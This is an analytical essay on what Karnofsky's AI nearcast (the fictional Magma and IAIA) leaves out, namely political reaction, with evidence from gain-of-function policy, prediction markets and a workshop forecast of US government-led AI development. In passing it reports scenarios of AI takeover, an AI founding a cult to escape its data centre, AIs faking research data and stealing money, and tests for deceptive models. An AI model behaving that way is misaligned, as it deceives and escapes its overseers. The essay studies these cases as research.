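# Political and societal change that AI nearcasts leave out

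## What a nearcast is and what it holds fixed

An AI nearcast is an answer to strategic questions about transformative AI that assumes a world otherwise similar to today's. Transformative AI is AI able to speed up science and the economy enough to change the world radically. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced nearcasting in 2022 in a series of essays. They discuss what a company should do if it is close to building such a system, cannot be sure the system is safe, and worries that somebody less careful will build one if it holds back.

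Karnofsky holds most of the world fixed. He assumes that governments, voters, investors and the AI company's own staff carry on much as they did in 2022, even as AI comes close to transforming everything around them. In reality, a government might take over the company, or voters might elect someone who campaigned on shutting it down. Advice that is sound under Karnofsky's assumptions might be useless if society changes in such ways, or it might still hold. Researchers have since gathered a good deal of evidence on this question from forecasts, simulation games, surveys and the record of what governments have done.

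### Transformative AI and the idea of a nearcast

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whatever its design and whether or not it resembles a human mind. Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, set the threshold at AI that brings about a qualitatively different future through an explosion in research and development. Karnofsky often means something more specific, which he calls PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"). This is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* he repeats his estimate that somebody will more likely than not develop it this century, and that there is a better than 10% chance it will arrive within about fifteen years.

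He came to nearcasting because he wanted to fund useful work, and many actions that would help under one theory of how things will go would do harm under another. People with what he calls the "caution" frame think a race to build powerful AI could leave everybody worse off, so they want less money flowing into AI and more trust between the major powers. People with the "competition" frame care most about who builds it first, and may want a favoured country or company to hurry. Choosing between the frames depends on questions such as how serious the threat is from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), and those are hard to answer about a technology that may be decades away.

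Nearcasting means assuming that transformative AI arrives in a world "otherwise relatively similar to today's". Karnofsky took the name from nowcasting. The polling site FiveThirtyEight, for example, used to publish a "Now-Cast" of who would win an election held that day, which is easier than predicting the result on the real date. Karnofsky thought it a bit much to imagine transformative AI arriving today, so he assumed a similar world instead. Elsewhere he compares the method to asking where a ship is pointed now instead of where it will end up.

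He gives several reasons for working this way. A world like the present one is the easiest to picture concretely, and a concrete answer is a starting point for asking how the future will differ and whether the differences change the advice. The stakes are also highest if transformative AI comes very soon, because there will be little time to react and thinking done beforehand will matter most. In that case the world will have changed little, so the assumption will be roughly true. Finally, someone who writes a nearcast every few years can see how the conclusions shift as the world changes, and may learn from the shifts.

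Karnofsky describes the benefits of nearcasting as speculative, says repeated nearcasts provide less than good feedback, and expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight. He admits that people are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures and that nearcasting is bound to be far less trustworthy than good natural science. One reader objected to the name because nearcasters lack the track record and quick feedback that nowcasters in polling and meteorology have. Karnofsky's defence is mostly that few people were doing this kind of work at all, that past futurists rarely put probabilities on their predictions, and that some features of the future are easier to predict than others. For example, he could predict that the world will warm over the coming decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now.

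In a footnote, Karnofsky says he trusts predictions about what a technology will make possible more than predictions about which products people will adopt or how their lives will change. He gives self-driving cars as an example of the harder kind, because predictions about them depend on how the technology interacts with regulation and the economy. Predictions about political reactions to AI surely also belong to the harder kind. That may be part of why he left those reactions out, though he doesn't say so.

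### Magma, a year before transformative AI

Karnofsky applies the method to one scenario, built around Magma, a fictional AI company he borrows from Cotra. Magma trains a single powerful model and then sets many copies of it to work on science and technology. In Cotra's version, Magma races ahead and takes only basic precautions against its AI seizing control from humans. Under those assumptions, she judged an AI takeover more likely than not. She adopted them to explore what would happen if people did not respond to warning signs, not because she believed them. In her experience, conversations about takeover kept turning to how people would respond, so she deliberately set that topic aside. She left it to Karnofsky to relax the assumptions.

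He relaxed the ones about Magma. His Magma takes the danger seriously and wants to know what to do about it. The scenario runs as follows:

- Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI soon, say within a year, and they have not already built it without noticing.
- The route is a method called human feedback on diverse tasks. Simplifying a lot, trainers give a model a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a wide range of tasks until it has become very good at earning the thumbs up.
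- Magma can hold back. It can deploy a given system 6 to 24 months later than it otherwise would, for the sake of safety, without worrying that a competitor will deploy a similar and less safe one in that time.
- Other changes to today's world are "fairly minimal".

The delay is possible because Magma is well ahead in money, algorithms or talent, or because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is, or both. Karnofsky assumes a figure for Magma's lead, though researchers have since measured how far real followers trail the leading developer. His figure covers only the gap between Magma and the next developer. The whole story could take longer than two years, since Magma spends much of it trying to stay ahead.

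"Fairly minimal" allows for a fair amount of progress in AI. Engineers may have found better designs for their models, but they still build them by trial and error and know little about what goes on inside them. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy. But it cannot yet fully automate research, economic growth has not passed 30% a year (roughly ten times the current world rate), and nobody has AI that would let them overpower everyone else.

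Together, these conditions imply that within about a year somebody could build an AI system that turns a world like the present one into a radically different one. Writers on AI call such a rapid change a fast takeoff. Karnofsky acknowledges this implication and names it as a key way in which reality is likely to differ from his scenario. He expects the real transition to go much faster than the vast majority of people imagine, but not quite as fast as that. He keeps the fast version because it lets him think about a few large decisions, such as whether to deploy one very powerful system, before tackling the messier case in which a company decides for the twentieth time that year whether to release something slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous.

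Politics would have time to play a role in that messier case, because in a slower transition AI would change jobs and public budgets for years before anyone built transformative AI. Karnofsky's scenario has almost no such period.

Cotra made a similar choice for a different purpose. She wrote that her scenario was not her mainline view, in which progress is slower and companies train and improve large models continuously over many years. She kept the economy and the pace of research near their present levels to avoid distracting speculation, and she thought her high-level conclusions would carry over to more realistic cases. That seems reasonable because she was asking how a certain kind of training shapes a model, and the training would probably have much the same effect whoever was in government. Karnofsky's question includes how a company should deal with its rivals and with the state,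 and leaving out political change is much less obviously harmless there.

### IAIA and the deployment problem

Karnofsky says Magma faces an alignment problem, which is how to build a powerful AI that behaves as its makers intend, and a deployment problem, which is how and when, if at all, to build and release powerful AI when nobody knows exactly how safe it is or how close others are to releasing their own. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, distinguishes action risk, the risk that Magma causes a catastrophe by deploying its AI, from inaction risk, the risk that someone less careful causes one if Magma doesn't deploy.

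For the deployment problem, Karnofsky adds a second invented body, the International AI Agency (IAIA), whose name he modelled on that of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog. IAIA tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and acts to censure or shut down dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit that AI companies allow to monitor them to an agency backed by a treaty. Its main tool is informal legitimacy. It has attracted top experts, it argues its recommendations well, and people commonly think governments should follow them by default. Karnofsky also imagines that the US Congress might authorise the executive branch in advance to act on IAIA's recommendations.

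The story then has three stages. In the first, nobody has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned, and Magma works to get one while IAIA tries to bring other companies up to Magma's standard. Once Magma succeeds, both organizations use its safe systems to protect the world against less careful developers, for instance by finding and patching security holes. When the danger from misaligned AI is very low, attention turns to people who might use aligned AI to seize power.

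Karnofsky assumes throughout that Magma and IAIA are good actors, in fact as well as in intention, and that each sees the other that way. He chose this "relatively rosy setup" because it brings out more of the strategies that might be possible. Relations could turn out less trusting, in which case Magma would do more on its own and IAIA might even become its adversary. He aims at an end state that leaves governance mostly as it is, with the same governments over the same populations, and he leaves improvements on that to the world as a whole. He presents this as a way to avoid distractions. The end state is a goal rather than a forecast, since he allows that by the last stage governments may have taken drastic action and several actors may be making credible attempts to dominate the globe.

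### Frozen, stipulated and absent

The political content of the scenario comes in three sorts, and they can go wrong in different ways.

Karnofsky holds institutions and the economy fixed. The scenario's governments, laws and markets are those of 2022, and any "substantial economic impact" from AI has no political consequences before Magma makes its decision. These assumptions become false as the world changes, so anyone who uses the nearcast later has to check how many still hold.

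Karnofsky stipulates the lead of 6 to 24 months, IAIA's legitimacy, and Magma's ability to act as a single decision-maker. Unlike assumptions that freeze present conditions, these can be false from the start. A real agency would have to earn the legitimacy that IAIA begins with. Magma has leaders and goals, but no board that overrules the chief executive and no research team that thinks the leaders are wrong. Karnofsky writes about the leading company alone "purely for convenience", saying he would tell other companies largely the same things. That is a fair reason to include only one company, but it doesn't address whether a company has a single will.

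Voters, investors and employees do not appear in the nearcast as people who could change what Magma does. Karnofsky had thought of them. In a later essay on what AI companies can do, he imagined a company that gives up profit for safety and said he would not want to run it with angry employees and investors asking about the value of their shares. He suggested that companies prepare for this, and he worried that shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for declining to deploy a dangerous product. A companion essay on governments mentions voters in one line, which says they can help by not putting terrible people in power. Karnofsky has since gone to work for Anthropic, a company of the kind Magma represents, according to the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

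The nearcast does include some politics. Magma can make deals with other companies, including mergers, to ease the pressure to race. Karnofsky wants people to lay the groundwork for policy before they need it. He also has Magma gather evidence of danger and use it to argue for slowing all AI development. If everything else fails, IAIA can recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI projects around the world, by cyberattack or the threat of military force if necessary, and Magma can argue for the same. Few people were discussing such strong measures so openly in 2022.

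But all of them are options for Magma and IAIA to use. These two good actors influence everyone else, and almost no one influences them. Competitors are the main exception, and even they affect Magma mostly by limiting its time, which Karnofsky sets at somewhere between six months and two years. He mentions commercial pressure as something that companies must resist, but nobody in the story applies it.

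This seems to have been a choice about what to work on first more than an oversight. A reader of the deployment essay despaired of society doing any of these things competently and asked whether it would be better to improve institutions first, with prediction markets or new voting systems. Karnofsky replied that such reforms might come too late and that their long-run effects are very hard to predict. He preferred to identify the specific measures that would reduce the largest risks, and then look for institutional changes that would help the world carry them out. That order makes sense as long as the measures do not depend on how institutions behave in the meantime.

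### Change from outside the story and from within it

Economists call a change *exogenous* if it comes from outside the model or story, and *endogenous* if something inside brings it about. Suppose a scenario includes a law that bans companies from training AI models larger than the ones they already run. The law is exogenous if the author decides that it takes effect in June whatever else happens. It is endogenous if it passes because, in the story, an AI system blacked out a city and frightened voters demanded action.

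The difference matters because endogenous changes react to what the main character does. An author can treat an exogenous law as one more fixed condition in Magma's world and work out the best plan around it, but the plan itself may help bring about an endogenous law. In the nearcast, the evidence of danger that Magma gathers supports the case for slowing down. In a world that reacts, publishing it might produce a slowdown, but it might instead persuade a government to take over Magma or to speed up. Karnofsky anticipated the last outcome, warning that whoever asks governments to intervene needs to know how to approach them, or the governments may decide to deploy the most advanced AI they can before their rivals do. This is one of the few places in the scenario where anyone outside Magma and IAIA responds in a way those two did not choose.

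The story also leaves time for such responses. Magma is up to a year from transformative AI and may then delay for up to two more, and any span of three years contains at least one US congressional election. In Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a darker story in which people pay little attention to the risks, AIs fake research data and steal money from bank accounts as the technology advances. Companies train their systems not to do it again, and the incidents become rarer, as far as anyone can tell. The theft victims might be expected to respond too, perhaps by complaining to their representatives.

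Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann's commentary on the alignment half of the series shows how much their estimates depend on the nearcast's conditions. Lifland put the chance that Magma avoids an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25%, and Siegmann put it at 56%. Both figures apply only inside the nearcast, and Lifland noted that he might be significantly more pessimistic if Magma had less than six months or were less cautious. They also doubted that a window of 6 to 24 months was likely. If the companies can cooperate, Magma might have more than two years. If they want to compete and spy on one another, it might have less than six months.

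One question left for further research is what would happen if Magma were a government instead of a company. Much of the scenario would then need rewriting, not just its dates. IAIA would be trying to censure or shut down a state. Deals to ease the race would be treaties, or something close to them, and a merger would hardly be possible. The lead over the nearest rival might be a military secret. In a democracy, the people deciding whether to wait another year for safety could lose their jobs at the next election, and their successors would inherit the AI system.

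## Arguments over whether society would react, and when leaving it out matters

Leaving politics out of a nearcast does little harm if politicians and voters would do nothing useful anyway, as Nate Soares came close to arguing in 2022. Matthew Barnett argued nearly the reverse in 2023, saying that people who worry about AI had badly underestimated how much everyone else would do about it.

### Soares and the lesson of COVID

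Soares was then the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. He was answering people who expect governments to behave sensibly after a "warning shot", meaning an AI disaster that frightens everybody but leaves time to act. In early 2021 he had urged effective altruists, a community of people who try to work out how to do the most good, to do all they could to make governments sane about biological risk. He saw this as practice for AI. His argument goes roughly as follows:

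1. COVID killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so governments had as clear a warning about pandemics as anyone could ask for.
2. A ban on gain-of-function research should have been one of the easier responses. Scientists doing this research alter a pathogen in ways that may help it spread, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. Governments pay for much of it, and hardly anyone gets rich from it.
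3. AI is a harder case, because enormous commercial interests want it to go ahead and the argument for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.
4. Campaigners had achieved approximately nothing on pandemics, so nobody should count on a competent response to an AI disaster.

Soares considered two possible replies. The first is that AI may go well with only small and imprecise help from governments, a view he said he didn't really understand. The second is that perhaps the advisers who cared about pandemics were too junior in 2021 and will have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy with this, but wanted to hear why they would be so much more effective in 2041.

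One reader replied with a list of dangers that governments had taken seriously. The United States reacted strongly to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments and companies repaired their software before the Y2K date bug could do much damage. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the Nunn-Lugar programme paid to secure and dismantle its weapons. Astronomers now track asteroids that might hit the Earth. In some of these cases, people acted before any disaster. The reader thought that whether society reacts depends on factors such as whether the danger threatens decision-makers personally, whether the harm is sudden, and whether somebody has a response ready.

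A defender of Soares answered that AI is a much harder problem than any of these. A government that handled AI as well as Y2K would still fail, on this view, so what advocates need is a government that performs better than any government ever has. COVID was probably their last good chance to find out whether they could bring that about. The defender didn't think people should give up on governments altogether, only that a plan is better if it still works when governments do badly. (Karnofsky's plan for Magma is exposed here, since IAIA's influence depends on governments taking its advice.)

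The main disagreement seems to be over how good the response has to be. Y2K can reassure someone who thinks alignment is moderately difficult, but not someone who thinks it is extremely difficult. Other readers doubted that COVID showed much about governments in general. One said influencing pandemic policy in the UK had felt easy. Another described how $30 billion for pandemic preparedness dropped out of President Biden's main spending bill, apparently because few voters were asking for it, and a third pointed out that Congress was still approving smaller sums.

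### What happened to the gain-of-function rules

Policy on risky pathogen research, Soares's own example, has changed since he wrote. In May 2024 the White House issued rules that put more pathogen experiments under special review, to take effect on 6 May 2025. The rules responded to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), but were narrower than an earlier proposal. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace them within 120 days and to have agencies stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

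The office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the magazine Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

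Federal agencies may no longer fund research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or substantially risks, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, defeating a vaccine and recreating an extinct agent (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Researchers and their institutions must attest that a project falls outside the definition, and a single independent board will review doubtful cases. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to publish guidance and 90 days to set up the board, and kept already paused projects on hold until both were in place.

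So campaigners can no longer say that nothing happened, but Soares's test was whether the world could coordinate on a ban, and it hasn't. The U.S. government's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) leaves privately funded research for a working group to explore, and only encourages other countries to stop. Four months later, Patnaik's *Beyond Fauci* (2026) described oversight of such research as still overwhelmingly national and fragmented.

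It is also unclear whether the ban is competent policy. The American Society for Microbiology complained that its broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said officials could apply it too loosely or too tightly, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

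This is some evidence against Soares and some for him. American officials did react, and they went further than he expected in 2022. But they did it by withdrawing government funding, which would do little to a company like Magma that raises its money from investors. They were also slow, since the ban came more than six years after the pandemic began. That roughly fits what one of Soares's readers had told him, that activists in other fields count on six to ten years for a major reform. Magma's whole story is shorter than that, lasting three years at most.

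### Barnett, Schubert and the inattentive humanity

Barnett thought that many stories about AI risk tacitly assume what he called an "inattentive humanity". His clearest example was Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 story about the coming decades. In it, somebody uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, and another AI tries to found a cult that will free it from its data centre. The public forgets each event within days, as it might forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert found this implausible. He said that people understand oil spills and don't take one as a sign of worse to come, whereas these harms would come from a poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year.

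Schubert had described the general problem in 2016 as *sleepwalk bias*, the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. He offered two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings of what will happen if nobody acts. Cotra's takeover scenario is a warning in this sense, and a reader who takes it for a prediction will come away too pessimistic.

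Schubert's critics offered counterexamples, including the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change. One noted that survivors of a disaster tend to decide afterwards that it wasn't so bad. Another pointed out that nobody has collected a representative sample of warnings and checked how they turned out, so each side can keep listing cases. Schubert conceded that people do sometimes sleepwalk, and that other considerations might outweigh the bias. He claimed only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens, probably because they don't distinguish enough between dangers that are easy to see and act on and dangers that aren't.

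Barnett had new evidence for the optimistic view. In 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI, the UK held a summit on AI safety, Congress held hearings, and many leading scientists signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. All this happened before AI had done much harm or had much effect on the economy. Judging by the timing, he thought impressive new language models caused the reaction more than lobbying by people already worried about AI did. He expected the reaction to grow because people think ahead and often listen to experts, AI will improve visibly over years instead of all at once, and people naturally care about not being killed by AI.

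Barnett then forecast a 60 to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Inspectors might run a model in a simulation, use a second model as a lie detector, or interrogate the model after altering its parameters, which he compared to getting it drunk. Oliver Habryka, another writer on AI risk, had told him he didn't expect any evaluation rules that would be robust against a deceptive AI. Barnett did not promise such rules either. He worried more about clumsy laws than missing ones, and gave the example of the 1998 US copyright law that made it illegal to get round digital locks even when no copying followed.

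The forecast has eight years left. Barnett wrote a question about it for Manifold, a prediction site where users bet play money. In February 2026 the market on such rules stood at 82%, as listed on the page for Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*. That is within his range, though bettors may disagree with him about which rules are sensible. Concern about deception has also reached ordinary policy debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposed US rules for the most advanced AI systems and listed their tendency to deceive developers, even during training, among the risks. But this is only a proposal, and the administration that followed Biden's rescinded the order Barnett had relied on.

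Traders were much less confident about the near future. In May 2026 they gave a 26% chance that the US would impose any new safety requirement on AI companies that year by statute or executive order, in Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. In June they gave a 35% chance of a binding law or agency rule on the very strongest models, in Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?*. Both markets are small. Low odds for one year are compatible with high odds for a decade. If the chance of a new requirement were 26% every year, independent of other years, it would reach about 59% over three years and 93% over the nine years from 2026 to the end of 2034. The years are surely not independent, since a Congress that refuses once may well refuse again. But the three-year figure is the relevant one for Magma, and it is too high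 to ignore in planning.

### Smoke and fire alarms

Barnett's article was partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares ran. Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students answered a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when they were coughing. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argued that people don't want to look panicky, so they try to seem calm while watching the others, who are doing the same.

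A fire alarm solves this by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the general abilities of a human mind, will never have such an alarm. There will be signs, but people will always be able to argue about them. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, observers learned mostly that chess was easier for machines than they had supposed. Leading researchers had said they would be convinced AGI was close only if they could see how to build it with the tools they had, their own jobs stopped feeling difficult, or an AI's conversation greatly impressed them. Yudkowsky thought these signs would come too late to be useful. A reader who returned to the essay after the release of ChatGPT asked whether ChatGPT's conversation was already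 impressive enough to count.

Barnett read this as part of a larger picture in which AI has no big visible effects until it takes over, and he thought 2023 had refuted it. That seems only half right. Yudkowsky's claim is about whether people agree that AGI is near, and experts still argued about that in 2023 while governments held summits and signed orders. People can react strongly to AI, out of anger over their jobs or an accident, without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. AI has since had incidents, and how governments responded to them is a more direct test than COVID. The lack of a fire alarm therefore doesn't justify holding politics fixed in a nearcast, but it does suggest that the reaction will start at an awkward time and may be aimed at something other than the danger Magma is worried about.

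Another reader observed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. If so, officials who had practised responding to an agreed trigger, such as a test result that obliges a company to pause, might treat it like an alarm even if the result were open to argument.

### When freezing politics is reasonable

Soares and Barnett ask whether society would react to AI, while Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks how much AI will have changed the world before AGI arrives. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares several paths. On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve itself very quickly. Institutions at that point are much as they are now, and the priorities are preparing to automate safety research and perhaps preparing a coordinated slowdown.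 On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI drives growth across many industries first. It makes some people enormously rich and puts large numbers out of work, and different groups may be in power by the time anyone can build AGI. For this path, Forethought suggests working on legal and technical rules for AI agents, and on keeping power balanced and governments legitimate.

On another path, "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information and make decisions before it does much else. Large-scale coordination might then become easier, unless the assistants people rely on mislead them. A plan built around how governments reach decisions today would not be worth much effort on that path.

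Karnofsky's nearcast is close to the silent path, but the economic impact he gives AI before Magma's decision belongs to the turbocharged path. The nearcast would be more consistent if that impact either changed politics or were left out.

Forethought considers two arguments for concentrating on the silent path. Progress to AGI might be so fast that other uses of AI have no time to spread. People who prepare now might also have unusual influence on that path, because the stakes would be extreme, few others would be working on the problem, and the political background would be fairly predictable. Assuming that politics stays the same is reasonable for anyone who accepts these arguments, or whose advice would be the same on every path. Forethought doesn't find the arguments very convincing, because technologies seldom advance in big jumps and existing AI already looks nearly good enough to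 transform some parts of society. It also doubts that people who worry about AI are well placed to help in a sudden explosion. It suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is the easiest to picture. Ease of picturing was also one of Karnofsky's reasons for nearcasting.

### A test for omitted forces

A nearcaster has to leave out nearly everything, so an omission is a problem only if it changes the advice. For a planner choosing one action, that happens only if including the missing force would change which action ranks first.

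Here is an invented example. A planner can fund lab-internal work, meaning safety measures that an AI company can carry out alone, or can prepare government inspectors. In a frozen world, politics stays as it is. In a reacting world, the government steps in, and inspectors who know what they are doing become very useful. Suppose the values are these:

| | Frozen world | Reacting world |
|---|---|---|
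| Lab-internal work | 3 | 1 |
| Preparing government inspectors | 1 | 4 |

Let *p* be the chance that the world is frozen. Lab-internal work is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, on average. Preparing inspectors is worth 1*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.6, and below that preparing inspectors is worth more. At 0.8, lab-internal work is worth 2.6 and preparing inspectors 1.6, so the planner loses nothing by ignoring politics, even though the assumption of a frozen world will turn out false one time in five. At 0.5, preparing inspectors is worth 2.5 and lab-internal work 2.

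If lab-internal work scored 5 in both worlds, it would be the best option whatever *p* was, and the planner could ignore politics. But a funder dividing a budget may have reason to move some money when *p* changes, even if the ranking stays the same, because the first million spent on an option usually does more good than the tenth.

Soares and Barnett disagree less about *p* than about the 4 in the table, the value of preparing inspectors in a world that reacts. Soares could accept that governments will react but still say they will do it so badly that good inspectors make little difference. If that value were only 1.5 and the others stayed the same, the planner should prepare inspectors only when *p* is below 0.2. Someone with Barnett's expectations would keep the 4 or raise it, since Barnett thinks rules are coming anyway and the useful work is in making them good.

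The planner's own action may change *p*, which so far has been treated as a fact about the world that the planner can only estimate. Suppose the chance of a frozen world is 0.7 if the planner works quietly inside the company. A planner who uses that figure for both options will choose lab-internal work, worth 2.4, over preparing inspectors, worth 1.9. Now suppose that preparing inspectors means briefing legislators, some of whom become worried and start drafting laws, so that the chance of a frozen world drops to 0.4. Preparing inspectors is then worth 2.8, which makes it the better choice.

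The effect can also go the other way. Suppose *p* is 0.5 if the planner does lab-internal work, which is worth 2. Having trained inspectors might reassure legislators that someone is already handling the problem, and raise *p* to 0.75. Preparing inspectors is then worth only 1.75, less than the lab-internal work, although it would be worth more than that work if *p* stayed at 0.5. Barnett considered a similar possibility, that superficial tests would quickly reassure people about deceptive AI, and doubted that it would happen.

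Forecasts can have such effects too, as *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* explains. A high forecast of disaster may frighten people into preventing it, and a low one may make them careless. The essay recommends conditional predictions, which a planner can make by estimating *p* separately for each action. Forethought thinks people might even change the path itself by speeding up uses of AI that help with coordination, so that these arrive before AGI.

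The implications for Magma depend heavily on when the reaction starts. If governments begin from nothing when Magma is a year from transformative AI, the gain-of-function record suggests that competent rules will arrive after the scenario ends. Karnofsky's advice would then probably hold even with politics included, because inspectors who arrive late would be of little use. On the turbocharged path, officials and voters would have been arguing about AI for years by then, and the inspectors, laws and grievances would already exist. In that case, Magma would be wrong to wait until it has solved alignment to arrange its dealings with the state.

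## Forecasts of government-led AI development

Magma may not get to choose how it deals with the state, because officials could take charge of its project before it is finished. Forecasts of the chance of this range from about one in ten to near certainty. The most careful estimate comes from a 2025 workshop held by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and described in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025).

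### What the workshop counted as government-led

The participants estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build the world's first "AIR-10" system, assuming someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035.

AIR-10 is AI that makes leading research teams ten times faster at their work on algorithms and model designs. In principle, one could test for it by randomly assigning teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI made after 2022 or for one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which teams had used the new system. The threshold is narrower than Karnofsky's PASTA because it covers only AI research.

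A project is government-led if the government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and acquires the finished model so that it can decide how to use it. A company may still run the day-to-day training and keep a copy of the model.

This definition is strict. If the White House got a daily report on a company's training run and could halt it at any time but never did, the project would not count as government-led, because the government would never acquire the model. A project would also not count if the law required companies to hand over a copy of any model with military uses but officials had no say over the training.

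Anderson-Samways and Delaney chose 2035 as the limit partly because a world broadly similar to today's is easier to forecast, which was also one of Karnofsky's reasons for nearcasting. But the participants could take political change into account, and they noted that the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032 made the question harder.

### How eleven people arrived at 34%

The organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 came. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, with experience in places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and the government divisions of two large AI companies.

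The three-hour online workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which pools expert judgement without requiring the group to agree. Participants first wrote down their own estimates and reasons. They then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms, looked at historical data, debated, and gave final estimates, which the organisers averaged.

The average was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts 40%, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to who accepted the invitation. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideally rational and well-informed forecaster. On average, these ranges ran from 11% to 61%.

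The 34% breaks down as follows:

| Form of project | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs, public or private | 14% |
| Single contractor | One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% |
| Government lab | A government lab does the whole project | 4% |
| Nationalization | A company starts the project and a government lab finishes it | 4% |
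| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% |

Two participants pointed out that the consortium came first partly because its definition is so broad. Four thought officials would not want to pick a winner among the companies. One added that a consortium might need only coordination, not a large sum from Congress.

The low figure for nationalization is also partly due to the definition. A project would count as a government lab if the government took over the company before the final push to AIR-10, but would not count as government-led at all if the takeover came after the training run, which two participants thought more likely. One participant worried that staff would resign in protest.

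Participants gave an average 46% chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control the project if the government led it. Multiplying this by the average chance they gave to government leadership yields roughly a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control. Four participants reasoned that national security would be the main motive for such a project. Others replied that the military might have to shut out foreign researchers, on whom the leading labs depend, and that the Energy Department has more supercomputers.

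### The historical cases and why participants stayed below them

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one they are forecasting. The organisers collected 35 American innovations, including the computer and the atomic bomb, and checked which would have met their definition of government-led. The share that would have met it was 78% for megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of GDP, 63% for ambitious projects in science and engineering, 57% for technologies with both helpful and harmful uses, 40% for general-purpose technologies, and 23% for past advances in AI.

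AIR-10 arguably belongs to all five groups, so the organisers built a tool that let participants choose how to weight them. The tool used a linear regression to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the chance of government leadership. With equal weights, it put that chance at 59%, with a 90% interval of 21 to 88%.

Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but the final average was 25 points below the tool's figure. Four participants thought the government would rather support private companies than replace them, because it trusts markets or lacks expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. Three expected the government to acquire a powerful system only after someone had built it. One noted that the government has led fewer big technology projects since the Cold War.

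These seem like good reasons to discount the history. Private AI labs are far ahead of government ones in chips and talent, whereas no company was selling atomic bombs in 1941. But the objection about speed applies only if AIR-10 comes soon. If it takes until the 2030s, the history becomes more relevant.

The discussion changed participants' estimates little. The organisers report that most changes were small, and first estimates predicted final ones with an R² of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. The R² alone does not show that estimates barely changed, since it would also be high if everyone had moved up by ten points. Participants did not become more certain either. The average width of their ranges was 48.9 percentage points at the start and 50.1 at the end.

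If the participants had disagreed because some knew facts that others didn't, exchanging reasons should have brought their estimates closer together. So the disagreement is probably about something harder to settle, such as how a government behaves when it feels threatened. But three hours may have been too short, or people may have been reluctant to change a number they had already written down. Planners should treat 34% as the middle of a wide range, which more workshops of this kind probably won't narrow much.

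### Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*

In *The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He worked on safety at OpenAI and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

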